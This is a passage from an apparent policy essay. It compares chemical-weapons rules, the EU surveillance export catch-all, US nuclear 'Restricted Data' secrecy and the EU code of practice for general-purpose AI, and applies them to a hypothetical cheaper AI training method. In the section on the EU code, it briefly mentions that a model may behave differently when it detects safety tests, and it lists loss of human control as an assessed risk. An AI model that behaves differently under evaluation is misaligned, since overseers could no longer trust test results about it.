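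Members adopted the broad families in November 2019, together with two other groups that Russia had proposed. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its objections after the other members accepted its additions. The change took effect on 7 June 2020. According to Costanzi Research, a chemistry research site, it brought the agents under the treaty's declaration and inspection rules, which are particularly strict for Schedule 1.

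In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok, which was not among the 300 billion chemicals. Kelle concludes that no list of chemicals will ever be complete. The general-purpose criterion covered the poisoning anyway, filling the gap in the schedules.

It did not identify a culprit. Russia first suggested that OPCW experts visit, but they never did. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries sent Russia formal questions, and Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer them. By the time Kelle wrote, no country had demanded an inspection. The treaty prohibited the poisoning, so the failure was in enforcement rather than in the definition.

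The criterion is also harder to apply than a list, because someone has to establish a purpose. Quantity helps to establish it when an army builds a stockpile, but much less when someone plans an assassination, because the small amount needed to kill one person could also be for legitimate research.

### The European catch-all for surveillance technology

A catch-all control applies to unlisted items when the exporter knows, or is told, of a harmful use or user. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes such controls as a response to technology that changes faster than lists can and to products that fall just outside a list's thresholds. The European Union already had catch-alls for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. Article 5 of its 2021 dual-use regulation added one for "cyber-surveillance items", meaning products specially designed to watch people covertly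 through data from information and telecommunication systems.

Under Article 5, an exporter needs a licence if officials say that an item is, or may be, intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter who is "aware" of such an intended use must tell the officials, who then decide whether to require a licence. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret "aware" as positive knowledge of the intended misuse. A theoretical risk is not enough, but the exporter must take steps to find out whether misuse is intended.

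Take a German company that sells software for recognising faces in stored video. An interior ministry abroad wants to buy it.

- If a ministry official tells the company's salesman that the police will use the software to find and torture demonstrators, the company is aware and must report the sale.
- If the company knows only that the country has a poor human rights record, that general risk does not amount to awareness. The company should still investigate this customer's plans.
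- If German officials have intelligence about the ministry, they can require a licence even though the company knows nothing.

A German official leaflet quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) warns that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as awareness.

All this assumes that the software is a cyber-surveillance item. The Council of the European Union says that such an item must have been designed mainly for covert surveillance, though it can have other uses, and that facial recognition can qualify. SIPRI points out that the case is unclear if the video comes from visible street cameras, because that kind of surveillance is hard to describe as covert.

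The catch-all can reduce both kinds of error in a list. It can stop a sale of unlisted software to secret police without requiring a licence for every sale to a shop. However, it depends on companies to report facts that could lose them a customer, which Human Rights Watch criticises as contrary to their interests. The rule would cover more sales if it required exporters to know less about the intended use. Flanders and Wallonia, two Belgian regions, already require a licence under the older catch-all when an exporter has only "grounds for suspecting" a prohibited use, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2026).

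SIPRI wrote in October 2024 that use of the new control had been "limited to date", probably in part because exporters did not know how to apply it. Businesses had asked for worked examples and case studies, but the Council's guidelines did not include any.

Later figures are consistent with limited use of the rule but do not prove it. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 320 applications to export listed and unlisted cyber-surveillance items in 2024. Three listed types account for 297 of them: 233 for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for intrusion software. If each application appears only once, at most 23 concerned unlisted items, and some of those were probably for other listed products. A low number could mean that exporters overlooked the rule or that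 they dropped doubtful sales before applying.

Officials issued 293 licences that year and refused 13, a refusal rate of about 4%. Journalists had found about the same rate for surveillance technology in the years before 2017. Human Rights Watch used freedom of information requests to identify exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. The data suggest that officials licensed those sales, in which case a wider definition would not have stopped them. The European Commission (2026) announced in June that it had begun a full evaluation of the regulation.

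### Nuclear data that is secret from creation

American nuclear law reverses the default of a control list by treating a whole category of information as secret until officials release it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created this category, called Restricted Data, which covers information about making or using nuclear weapons and about the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes this information as "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is an academic with no government funding.

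A rule that makes all ideas in a field secret from the start covers discoveries that a list would miss until officials noticed and added them. It also removes the publication exclusion, so scientists cannot exempt their results by planning to publish them. However, the rule makes harmless ideas in the field secret too, and a scientist may need the government's permission to discuss her own idea.

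The best-known test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. He had no access to classified documents and pieced the design together from public sources and interviews.

The government sued to stop the article, arguing that it contained Restricted Data regardless of where Morland had found the facts. In March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, but that wrongly letting it publish could contribute to a nuclear war. Someone choosing between a broad and a narrow list has to make the same comparison of unequal harms.

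The injunction lasted six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court ruled on whether the government can treat a private person's ideas as secret from the moment they are conceived. By suing, the government also drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed that Morland was close to the truth.

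### Why nuclear secrecy worked as well as it did

People who think secrecy would fail for AI often explain its success with nuclear weapons by saying that the key facts were hard to do without, easy to recognise as dangerous, and of little use to anyone without large industrial plants. The history supports the last claim much better than the other two.

Historians generally think that secrets passed on by spies in the American bomb project saved the Soviet Union a year or two of work. But other scientists could find the same answers themselves. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists to design a bomb without using any secrets, and by 1967 they had a credible design. By 1979 five countries had tested hydrogen bombs.

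Officials could easily recognise a blueprint for a warhead, but *The Progressive* case shows how hard it was to recognise the separate facts that went into one. Many of Morland's facts were harmless on their own. During the lawsuit, a researcher found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, because officials had declassified it by mistake.

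The Livermore physicists had no plutonium, however, so they could not have built their bomb. Making plutonium or enriching uranium takes large, expensive plants that satellites and inspectors have a good chance of finding. Secrecy about how to build these plants probably mattered more than secrecy about how to design the bomb. Pakistan's programme, for example, relied heavily on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a European enrichment company in the 1970s.

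Data centres are the closest equivalent in AI, but a better training method lets a company manage with a smaller data centre, whereas a country with a better bomb design still needs a plant to produce its uranium or plutonium. Barnett's finding that researchers could develop many new methods on only a few chips weakens the comparison further. A government could apply the legal rule for nuclear data to AI, but it would not get the physical bottleneck that made nuclear secrecy much more effective.

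### The European code for general-purpose AI

In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice that AI developers can sign to show they comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities needed for this classification if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the former American entry for model weights. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

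Developers who sign must assess four named risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code suggests where to look, and the capabilities it mentions include automating AI research.

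For example, the developer of a new chatbot tests whether the chatbot helps untrained people plan a biological attack. The developer compares the result with risk levels it defined beforehand, adds safeguards if necessary, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. If the chatbot shows a dangerous ability outside the four named risks, the developer has to assess that as well.

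This corrects a kind of under-inclusion found in every list of techniques, because the developer has to test for a dangerous ability whether it came from a new network design, better data or another model's answers. It also avoids restricting a harmless training method just because it resembles a dangerous one. However, the developer has to pay for difficult tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects them. The code also leaves much to companies' discretion, since they define their own levels of acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge their reasoning.

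Testing requires a model, and the Commission treats a model's life as starting with its main large training run. Signatories agree to check their models during training as well as before release, but small experiments on a new method come before that run. The AI Act also generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A team could therefore discover and publish a hazardous method without doing anything that the code asks it to assess.

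### One training method under four rules

In a hypothetical case, three researchers at a small company find a way to train a frontier model with a tenth of the usual computing power. They have tested it on eight chips, want to sell cheaper medical software, and plan to publish. The table applies the European code as it stands, and the chemical, export and nuclear rules as if lawmakers had adapted them to AI.

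| Rule | While the researchers develop the method | When they publish it | When another company trains a model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose criterion | Allowed, because the purpose is peaceful | Allowed | Depends on the company's purpose |
| Catch-all | Not covered | Probably not covered, since there is no particular customer | Covers exports to a known misuser |
| Secrecy from creation | Secret as soon as they write it down | A crime without permission | The company needs permission to use the method |
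| European code | Not covered | Not covered | The company assesses the model if it counts as a systemic risk |

The general-purpose criterion works poorly here because it targets people who mean harm. The researchers mean well, and the company that uses their method to build something it cannot control may also mean well. Lawmakers could remove "cheaper general-purpose AI" from the permitted purposes, but they would then have to define it, and Article VIII of the MIRI treaty already has that problem. Checking quantities does not help either, because anyone with one copy of a method can make unlimited copies.

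The catch-all would require the researchers to report a request for help from a foreign laboratory that they knew was building cyberweapons. Once they published the method, the laboratory would no longer need to ask. Officials could try to send a notice before publication, but only if they knew the method existed.

Of the four rules, only secrecy from creation could restrict the method before publication, and only if the law covered something as broad as "information about training advanced AI". A law that broad would also make thousands of ordinary results secret, including many from safety research. In the United States, the rule would face the First Amendment objections that Bernstein raised. Researchers in a country without the rule could still publish the same idea.

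The method could even leave some models outside the European code. A model that used to take 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, five times the Act's threshold, would now take 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would first have to notice that a model trained with so little computation was unusually capable. If the company instead used the saved computation to train a larger model, the code would apply as before.

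### Discretion and fair notice

Critics of open standards say that they let officials decide what the law means after the event, when a researcher can no longer change what she did. This is a serious objection if the penalties are severe. Let *b* be what a project is worth to a researcher, *F* the cost to her of a prosecution, and *p* the chance of one. If she cares only about the average outcome, she will give up when

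pF > b

If a researcher's project is worth $20,000 and a prosecution would cost her $1 million in legal fees and lost work, she gives up the project once her chance of being prosecuted is above 2%. A vague rule could therefore deter her from harmless work even if officials interpreted it sensibly in 97 cases out of 100. A clear list could bring that chance close to zero for a project it doesn't cover.

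Many lists do not make clear what they cover, as Bernstein and Hewlett-Packard found with entries that described software by its function. Numerical entries are usually much clearer, but nobody has found a number that measures how dangerous a research idea is.

Open standards also differ in how much notice they give. Most chemists never worry about the general-purpose criterion, because they know they are not making weapons. The European catch-all protects an exporter who investigated a customer and honestly found nothing. When officials use their power to require a licence, they tell the exporter exactly which sale they mean, much as the Commerce Department named two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Restricted Data gives researchers the least notice, because an idea can be secret before its author has any reason to suspect it.

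The knowledge test gives exporters fair notice, but it also weakens the catch-all, because a company that finds no evidence of misuse can go ahead with the sale. Lowering the test to "grounds for suspecting" would catch more harmful sales but would also make careful companies abandon more harmless ones. Lawmakers who switch from a list to an open standard therefore still have to choose between covering too much and covering too little.

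The objection about discretion is partly a complaint about secrecy. People can learn what an open standard means if they can read how officials applied it in past cases, but exporters can learn little this way about the European catch-all. A group of experts from the Commission and member states decides case by case whether an unlisted product counts as a cyber-surveillance item. The Commission's guidelines separate figures on products from figures on destinations, so outsiders often cannot tell which products went where. The Commission says this protects exporters' commercial secrets, which is a reasonable concern when only a few companies sell a product.

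AI officials would face a harder version of this problem, because publishing an explanation of why a method is dangerous could help someone use it. They could publish their reasons for releasing harmless methods and withhold the details of dangerous ones. The body that redraws the MIRI treaty's categories would need a similar practice. Researchers would also need binding answers by a fixed deadline and a right of appeal, as Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for biological data.

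The objection applies much more strongly to replacing a list with an open standard than to adding an open standard to a list. When the new American biology policy dropped its list of agents, most biologists lost a quick way to confirm that it didn't apply to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention kept its schedules of chemicals for declarations and inspections and used an open standard for the prohibition, so chemists can look up what to report and the ban still covers the use of unlisted chemicals as poisons.

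A similar AI law could use a list with numerical thresholds to decide which projects developers must report, and punish only people who knowingly help someone cause serious harm. If the list wrongly included a harmless project, the team would have to file a report but would not be prosecuted. The three researchers with eight chips would still be free to publish unless the list covered experiments that small, in which case many university laboratories would have to report too.
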